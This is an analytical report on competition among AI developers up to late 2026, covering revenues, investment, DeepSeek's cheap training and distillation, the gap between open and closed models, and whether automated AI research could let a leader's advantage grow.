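| OpenAI, yearly rate at the end of November | $50 billion | | Unnamed sources |

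*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) covers the filing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) give OpenAI's third-quarter figures, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives its yearly rates.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gave a higher figure for OpenAI, quoting unnamed sources who said in September that its yearly rate was nearing $70 billion. The finance chief's later statement makes that hard to believe. The sources may have been thinking of a forecast, since OpenAI reportedly told investors it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

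Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through partners such as Amazon, then records the partners' share as a cost. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing together took about 19% of its revenue. Subtracting the same share from its third-quarter revenue would leave almost $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

Anthropic released its first chatbot months after ChatGPT, and its investors did extremely well. The company was worth around $20 billion in 2024. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share sale on record, and its shares were worth about $1.3 trillion in total at the end of their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the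 sale and still had $131 billion of it. The company had passed OpenAI in revenue while using up only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

That is a return for shareholders, and it depends on profits that Anthropic has yet to make. The company still had an operating loss, and its quarterly growth had slowed from more than 140% to about 47%.

### Why the followers kept investing

The market grew fast enough for a follower to succeed without the leader shrinking. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even as Anthropic overtook it. Much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code, a tool for programmers, rather than from persuading people to give up ChatGPT. A programmer who uses an AI tool this month will also probably need one next month, whereas a hepatitis C patient needs no more treatment once cured.

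Customers could also switch easily. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must still pay for the computing it has committed to buy. A software company that buys several developers' models from the same cloud provider can often switch models without changing supplier. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled for two months. People familiar with the company blamed the stall largely on the poor reception of a later model, GPT-6.2.

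When customers can switch easily, rivals can catch up faster but find it harder to profit from catching up. That problem discouraged followers in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues. AI developers could at least hope to lead for a while, and some of their customers were loyal. ChatGPT lost first place on Epoch's index many times, but in late 2026 it still had well over a billion weekly users, about 100 million of them paying.

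Staff and ideas moved between companies too. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI had built ChatGPT on Google's published research. In May 2023 someone leaked an internal Google memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", because outside developers were adapting freely available models at rapidly falling cost. Azoulay and colleagues agreed that patents and secrecy were unlikely to keep new companies out for long.

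Investors were also betting on a much larger prize than anyone had won so far. Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation was about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That valuation makes sense only if the company will earn far more in future, and some investors expect AI to take over a large share of the world's work. A follower that sees a 10% chance of winning a $5 trillion prize could justify spending up to $500 billion, however many rivals are ahead of it.

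These beliefs can change quickly. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, and some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion a month later. Part of the fall came after Anthropic showed investors its finances, and part after a sharp drop in technology shares. A follower that depends on outside investors could lose its funding this way without falling further behind.

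Google had another reason to invest, because a chatbot could take away the searches that earned most of its profit. Before ChatGPT, releasing LaMDA would have put that profit at risk for an uncertain gain, which is an example of the replacement effect. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google could lose searches whether or not it had its own chatbot, so holding back no longer protected them. Google also worried about errors, with good reason. Bard gave a wrong answer in its first advertisement, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.

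Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter and by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $63.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Finance.ua reports that Google's managers admitted they could not yet earn as much advertising revenue from AI answers and Gemini as from ordinary search links. Google kept promoting its AI products anyway, which fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument about preemption.

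### How Meta started again after Llama 4

Meta is the clearest case of a company that spent more after falling behind. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and Meta delayed the largest version. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. It also reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

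Meta's capital spending rose from about $72 billion in 2025 to a planned $135–145 billion in 2026. This increase is weaker evidence that Meta was responding to the disappointment over Llama 4 than the Scale deal and the hiring are. Meta had already announced a large increase in January 2025, before the model came out, and it uses many of its computers to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Business Standard also attributes part of a later increase to more expensive components.

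Investors were less supportive of Meta's spending than of Alphabet's. When the two companies each raised their spending plans by about $10 billion in April 2026, Alphabet's shares rose by more than 6% and Meta's fell by a similar amount. City AM's *Big Tech results* attributes the difference to Alphabet's cloud business, which was already earning money from AI, while Meta had no cloud customers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, admitted that he did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop.

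Zuckerberg could continue because advertising paid for most of the work and he controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Another chief executive with the same results might have had to stop. Eventually, advertising could no longer cover the cost. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2012, and the company planned to raise $95 billion from investors. Muse was still very expensive to run, though Meta expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

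Google also planned to spend more after it missed the June 2026 launch date for its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and fell behind in tools for programmers. In July it raised its capital spending forecast by $15 billion and said it was devoting a significant part of its computing power to training Gemini 4, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. The extra $15 billion may have had little to do with the delay, since Google attributed it to strong demand for its cloud services and to new capacity arriving sooner than expected. The shift toward Gemini 4 is better evidence that, when there will be another round, a follower can give up on catching the leader's current product and aim for the next one.

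### Whether the spending is a bubble

Followers might have kept competing only because investors were funding almost any AI company. If so, their persistence is weak evidence about whether continuing was worthwhile. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. OpenAI had promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, 15 times its yearly revenue, just as its growth stalled.

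Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. Google and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD bought shares in Anthropic alongside its public offering, and Anthropic buys computing from all three, directly or through cloud companies. Part of the demand that suppliers report therefore depends on their own investments. OpenAI is a large enough customer that trouble there would hurt several suppliers at once.

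The best evidence against a bubble is that customers pay much more for Claude than it costs to run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. Businesses were also buying more from the cloud companies. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, Microsoft's grew by 48% and Amazon's by 39%.

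These figures show that customers value today's models, but companies are building for much larger sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could close that gap soon if it kept growing as fast as it had, but it would struggle if competitors forced prices down. OpenAI had already cut some prices and told investors that more cuts were possible.

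Another objection is that large companies were only defending their old profits. This explanation fits Google well and Meta less well, since chatbots threatened social networks less directly than search. It doesn't fit Anthropic or xAI, which had no old profits to defend. Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to competing developers, and Amazon owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies can profit whoever is ahead, so their spending is poor evidence of how followers respond to a lead.

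### Followers with rich backers

The companies that stayed in the race had unusual access to money. Google and Meta could draw on enormous advertising profits, Musk backed xAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. The historian Margaret O'Mara says in *Will DeepSeek disrupt American AI's first-mover advantage?* (Hughes, 2025) that this distinguishes AI from earlier technologies such as web browsers. The first AI companies had to turn to the large technology companies because only those had the money and data centres they needed.

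Azoulay and colleagues predicted that this dependence would leave a few large companies in control of the most advanced models, with newcomers mostly building products on top of them. Anthropic did much better than they predicted for newcomers, although nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Its success is a poor guide to the prospects of a start-up without such partners. That start-up would have to build models much more cheaply or stop trying to build the most advanced ones.

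## DeepSeek and the companies that stopped training frontier models

By the time DeepSeek showed how cheaply a follower could train a strong model, several other followers, including one that had raised $1.5 billion, had stopped trying to build frontier models. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, only four months earlier.

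### What R1 matched and what it cost

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes R1's performance as comparable to o1's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. It also couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators.

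The $5.6 million that news reports often gave as R1's training cost was the figure for training V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

Both figures cover only the final training. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial experiments from its figure, which also omits salaries and the purchase price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost more than $60 million at $30,000 each.

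The stated computing time is believable, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of this elevenfold difference probably came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, eleven times as many.

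### How followers save on research

A follower that has to discover everything itself also pays for experiments that fail. DeepSeek reduced that cost for others by publishing its method. To train R1's reasoning, DeepSeek gave the model questions with answers that a computer could check, and had it attempt each question 16 times. The training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on

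(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In an early version of R1, this method raised the score on the mathematics exam from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, even though OpenAI had not published its method, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Knowing that such a model was possible gave them a reason to look for the method. In biology, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

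DeepSeek also released the weights, or trained parameters, of V3 and R1. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, whereas customers can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. The final stage of training, which produced R1, accounted for about 5% of the combined cost of training V3 and R1. A company that started with V3's weights could therefore avoid the other 95%, but it would still need its own training questions because DeepSeek kept its training data private.

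A follower can also copy a model whose weights are secret by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique usually called distillation. DeepSeek tested this by training smaller models on R1's answers. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the mathematics exam, not far below R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

DeepSeek may have benefited from OpenAI's models in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, but denies that DeepSeek deliberately added such answers in the last phase of V3's initial training. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation. A year later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed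 only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has a similar complaint about someone who prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several times over, but probably not by the factor of roughly ten that separates many Chinese developers from the leading American ones. It doubts that published research closes the rest of the gap, because the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too. MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

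### Why cheap followers did not stop the leaders

Cheap copying can make a new model unprofitable for the company that develops it first. Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and is obsolete after a year. It earns 15 a month until a rival matches it and 2 a month afterwards. The model earns 154 if rivals need ten months to match it, but only 76 if they need four, in which case the leader should not develop it.

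Investors seemed to fear something like this. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. But Nvidia sells chips, and investors may just have expected developers to need fewer of them. Alphabet's shares also fell that day, though by much less, and Meta's rose.

The leading companies did not cut back. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the previous year. Companies plan such budgets months ahead, so the announcements don't show that R1 made them spend more. But they raised their plans later in the year, when they could have reduced them. In March, the Japanese company SoftBank also agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI.

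R1 did put pressure on prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model that people could try for free. In June it cut the price of o3, the successor to o1, by 80%. Competition from Google and lower running costs could also explain these cuts.

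A leader can still profit from a model that rivals quickly imitate if its customers stay. In the example, if the leader still earns 10 a month after a rival matches its model, its total is 140 and the model is worth developing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but R1 seems to have taken few business customers from the leaders, even though DeepSeek's app briefly topped the American download charts.

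The open-weight models of 2026 are a harder test of the idea that an early leader discourages its rivals from investing. Cloutier and colleagues think that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both Chinese models, can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Open-weight models are also cheap. DeepSeek, for example, charges about $0.59 to $1.19 for a million output tokens, depending on the time of day, compared with $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*.

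Prices per token can mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others to complete the same task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compares the cost of whole tasks. On security tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. Yet Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026. Its growth had slowed, but other limits could explain that just as well as cheaper rivals.

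### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found on its index of general ability that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. AISI's figures and the newer ones in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover narrower skills.

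| Skill | Published | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber security | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Following furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber security | 16 October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI thought the cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability AISI had seen. Open models had not yet matched those advances.

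AISI's range of four to seven months also understates how far behind DeepSeek was. V4-Pro was about five months behind on short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that even GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

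Developers can train a model to do well on public tests, which makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would be closer to eight. The private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies that host an open model may run it badly.

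A four-month lag also doesn't mean that a follower will catch up in four months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. The time needed to catch up depends on chips and staff the follower has yet to acquire.

DeepSeek's latest models compete mainly on price. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) replaced V4-Pro with the cheaper V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1-Pro was ready. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that early outside tests suggested good value for money more than a lead in ability. An update followed on 17 October, but DeepSeek's release list still had no V4.1-Pro on 10 November.

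In DeepSeek's own tests, the October update beat Claude Opus 5 at programming. On a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the update scored 45, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. DeepSeek's model was also unusually likely to invent an answer when it didn't know one, so a company that needs reliable answers may still pay for the leader's model.

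### Five companies that stopped or cut back

Four start-ups gave up frontier training in the year before R1 appeared, and Apple later chose to build on Google's models.

| Company | Money raised | Decision | Stated reason | What it did instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | March 2024 | New focus on business customers | Adapted AI models for businesses |
| Adept | $415 million | June 2024 | Raising money for models would distract from its product | Software that carries out office tasks |
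| Character.AI | about $190 million | August 2024 | Good models were available from others | Chatbot characters using other companies' models as well as its own |
| 01.AI | not fully disclosed | January 2025 | Only large companies could afford the largest models | Smaller models, then business software built on DeepSeek |
| Apple | none needed | January 2026 | Google had the most capable technology | Based its next models on Gemini |

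Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI were outspent. Adept wanted to build general AI models and a product that used them, but decided it could not keep raising enough money for both. Character.AI's interim chief executive later told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up.

Training a strong model cheaply did not keep 01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, in the race to build the largest ones. The company said it had trained Yi-Lightning for about $3 million, less than DeepSeek's figure for V3, and the model ranked among the world's best in a popular comparison in October 2024. Three months later, Lee said 01.AI would no longer pursue the largest models. DeepSeek's R1 can't have caused that decision, because it had not come out yet, but 01.AI soon began selling products based on DeepSeek's models instead.

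Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and released a model in March 2024 that it claimed was close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its 70 employees, leaving the company with its model but few people who could build the next one.

A shortage of money is hard to separate from a loss of staff, because researchers want to work where they can use the most computers. Inflection's founders might have stayed if the company could have matched Microsoft's spending. Adept also lost its leaders to Amazon, and Character.AI lost its leaders to Google. But both named the cost of training as a problem, while Inflection had recently raised enough for at least one more attempt at a frontier model.

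The companies that hired these researchers also paid the start-ups for licences to their technology. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, Amazon paid Adept about $330 million, and Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion, many times what its investors had put in. These payments made it more attractive for the start-ups to stop training frontier models, because their investors could recover some or all of their money, and the offers might not have lasted.

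Deals like these let a rich company remove a rival, though that was probably not the main aim here. Britain's competition regulator cleared Microsoft's deal in September 2024 because it did not consider Inflection a strong competitor. The researchers also kept working on frontier models, so the number of people in the race did not necessarily fall even though the number of companies did. Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, and Suleyman's team at Microsoft released its own large model in 2025.

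Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could afford to keep training its own large models. Instead it agreed to base its next generation of models on Gemini, for a reported $1 billion a year. Apple had lost researchers, including the head of its model team, whom Meta hired in July 2025, but it could have paid to replace them if it had considered a frontier model essential. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so access to a good model matters more to it than owning one. It continued to develop smaller models that run on its phones, which should make it easier to return to larger ones.

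### Who keeps training

Open-weight models may discourage other followers more than they discourage the leader. Suppose a company's product would earn 100 with its own frontier model, which costs 50 to train, or 80 with a free model. Training its own model would leave it with 50, so it should use the free one. If no free or cheap model were available, it would train its own. Character.AI and 01.AI both made similar choices to use existing models instead of training their own frontier models.

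Companies that rely on free models need someone to keep releasing them. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading open models were once almost always Meta's, but that all of them came from China in the year to February 2026. Epoch AI notes that Meta has moved toward closed models and that Alibaba, another large Chinese developer, has shown signs of doing the same. R1 led other companies to open their models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it decided to release its weights.

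The followers that still train large models mostly have money that doesn't depend on their models selling well. Google and Meta have advertising, and DeepSeek has its founder's hedge fund. Zhipu has received investment from several Chinese city governments, which may value a local AI industry as well as a profit. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was American restrictions on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI expects those restrictions to stop Chinese developers from closing much of the gap in the next two or three years.

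A follower can also keep going by serving a narrower market. Mistral, a French developer, sells to European companies and governments that want to run AI on their own computers or avoid depending on American suppliers. Its customers include the French armed forces. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and that December it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters. Mistral's customers may accept a model months behind the frontier, but they could get one by running DeepSeek's weights themselves. Mistral therefore has to offer them something besides the model, such as technical support or a supplier they trust.

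## Whether automated AI research could make a lead last

Mistral can sell models that are months behind the frontier as long as its customers accept the gap. That gap could grow if AI systems took over the work of developing better ones. The leader would have the best systems for AI research and would use them to build even better ones, so a lead of a few months could widen until no follower expected to earn anything by continuing to invest.

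### How a four-month lead could grow

Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a follower when it finishes a model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. By the time the follower has an equally good model, the leader has done work that would have taken six months at the old pace. The follower then speeds up as well and needs four months to do the same work. It is still four months behind, but the difference in ability between the two companies' models is 50% larger than before.

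Faster research therefore widens the gap in ability first. The gap in time grows only if the leader also has an advantage, such as more computers, that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level.

A follower may keep investing despite a wider gap in ability if its customers, like Mistral's, will accept an older model. But if each new model makes the last one nearly worthless, the follower stands to earn less every time research speeds up, and eventually its expected return falls below its remaining costs.

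### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models what happens when two rival economies have AI that can do any work a person can. One economy starts ahead, and the model follows three main gaps between them:

- technology, or how productive each unit of human or AI labour is
- deployment, or how much AI labour the economy uses
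- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI

The income gap between the leader and the follower depends on their gaps in AI deployment, hardware and technology, along with ordinary capital such as factories. The deployment and hardware gaps tend to close by themselves as the follower adopts AI and builds data centres. The technology gap may also close as the follower copies the leader.

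Three feedback loops can widen the gaps instead. Better AI may speed up the development of still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. Wider use of AI may produce data that improves it, which leads to wider use. The leader may also spend its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from that use.

A lead is temporary if the follower catches up faster than these loops pull the leader ahead. Otherwise the lead keeps growing, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. Because the model measures gaps in logarithms, modest differences in the rate have large effects. If a twofold lead closes at a rate of 0.14 a year, it shrinks to about 1.4-fold after five years and 1.2-fold after ten. If the lead grows at that rate instead, it becomes fourfold after five years and sixteenfold after ten.

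A lead can last even if AI doesn't speed up its own development. When hardware is plentiful and both gaps would close on their own, the lead lasts if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

Here β is how strongly using AI improves it, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use. λx and λz are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close, which Sytsma writes as negative numbers. If both rates are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the lead grows.

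Scarce hardware changes the condition to

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ),

where μ is how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap would close. Suppose λx and λh are −0.15 and μ is 0.05, so the right side is 0.015. The lead fades if β is 0.2 and lasts if it is 0.4. A shortage slows the leader at first, but it can end up protecting the leader if the follower can't afford to expand as quickly.

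Each economy in Sytsma's model invests by a fixed rule, so the follower never decides whether to quit. The model shows how competing might become less rewarding, but not when a real follower would quit.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. The longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded.

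These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not estimates of what will happen. The model draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about 62.5% of runs a lead in technology feeds on itself by assumption, and the equations guarantee that it lasts. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5% of the other runs did, and in more than half of them the lead in technology faded.

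The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying by the follower. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. The ranges for β and ρ run from 0 to 1 because no historical evidence narrows them.

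The model also keeps these rates constant, but it seems plausible that followers would copy faster as they fell further behind. In that case, Sytsma notes, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then.

### Whether early action beats strong action

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains to slow both its research and its use of AI. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. Both responses aim to hold the leader back, and the simulations do not include a follower that spends more on its own AI instead.

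The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Response | Strength | Runs where technology feeds on itself | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

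Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. Timing clearly matters in the runs where technology speeds up its own development. Strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps in those runs if it began early, more than twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. The conclusion is too sweeping for the other runs. Strong denial that began at a fivefold gap still worked 93% of the time there, so weak early action could hardly have done better.

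Denial fails so often in the first group partly because Sytsma's version is mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps growing. A harsher policy might work better, but it would be more likely to provoke retaliation, which the model leaves out.

Acting early also means acting on weaker evidence. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma warns that it may be too late to change the outcome by the time anyone is certain which feedback loop is at work. But a follower that acts too soon may spend resources restraining a leader whose advantage would have faded anyway.

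### How much AI research AI does

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development comes from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing the share of AI development work that AI does. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

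Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its own work, so outsiders have good reason to want an independent check. Even if the ratings are right, they don't directly measure how much faster research became. If the 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

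The gain from automating AI research could also be smaller, because people have to check what AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety report, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

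AI could make research faster without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI's ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI's ability > 1.

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, developers must double their research effort each time efficiency doubles to keep improving it at the same pace.

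By one estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress can sustain itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, so the next doubling takes longer unless the company adds people or computers. To reach 15% a point, Claude would have had to make the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

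Even 9% may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. They cite a wider survey of technical workers who reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2–4% a point over the same 16 points. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

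The figure could also be rising. It is an average over more than a year, and newer models may help more per point than older ones did. The engineers were surveyed in April 2026, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share of work led by Claude at just 1% in March, so most of the increase to 26% probably came too late to affect their answers. METR also warned that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it, so a company can't rule out rapid acceleration just because people are still involved.

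A burst of progress could still end if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only from 100 to 50. The leader would reach 50 first, but followers could catch up once it had nothing left to gain from that step. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks where it can easily check its answers, such as programming, so a leader could pull far ahead in those tasks without gaining as much in others.

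New models also take time to become useful for research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both this delay and the growing difficulty of further improvements. If the leader needs six months to turn a better model into faster research, a rival four months behind can match that model before the leader benefits from it.

### What helps followers keep up

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. A model that takes 90 units to train today would take 30 next year and 10 the year after. A follower can use these improvements to match old models with less computing power, but the leader can use them too.

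Followers with few computers may benefit less. By another estimate, algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over three years, those rates would compound to almost 16-fold for large runs and 3.4-fold for small ones.

Leaks would help followers more if AI did the research. A follower that stole the leader's best model would get the leader's AI researchers as well as its product. The follower would still need computers to run them, just as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after its spies obtained the American bomb design.

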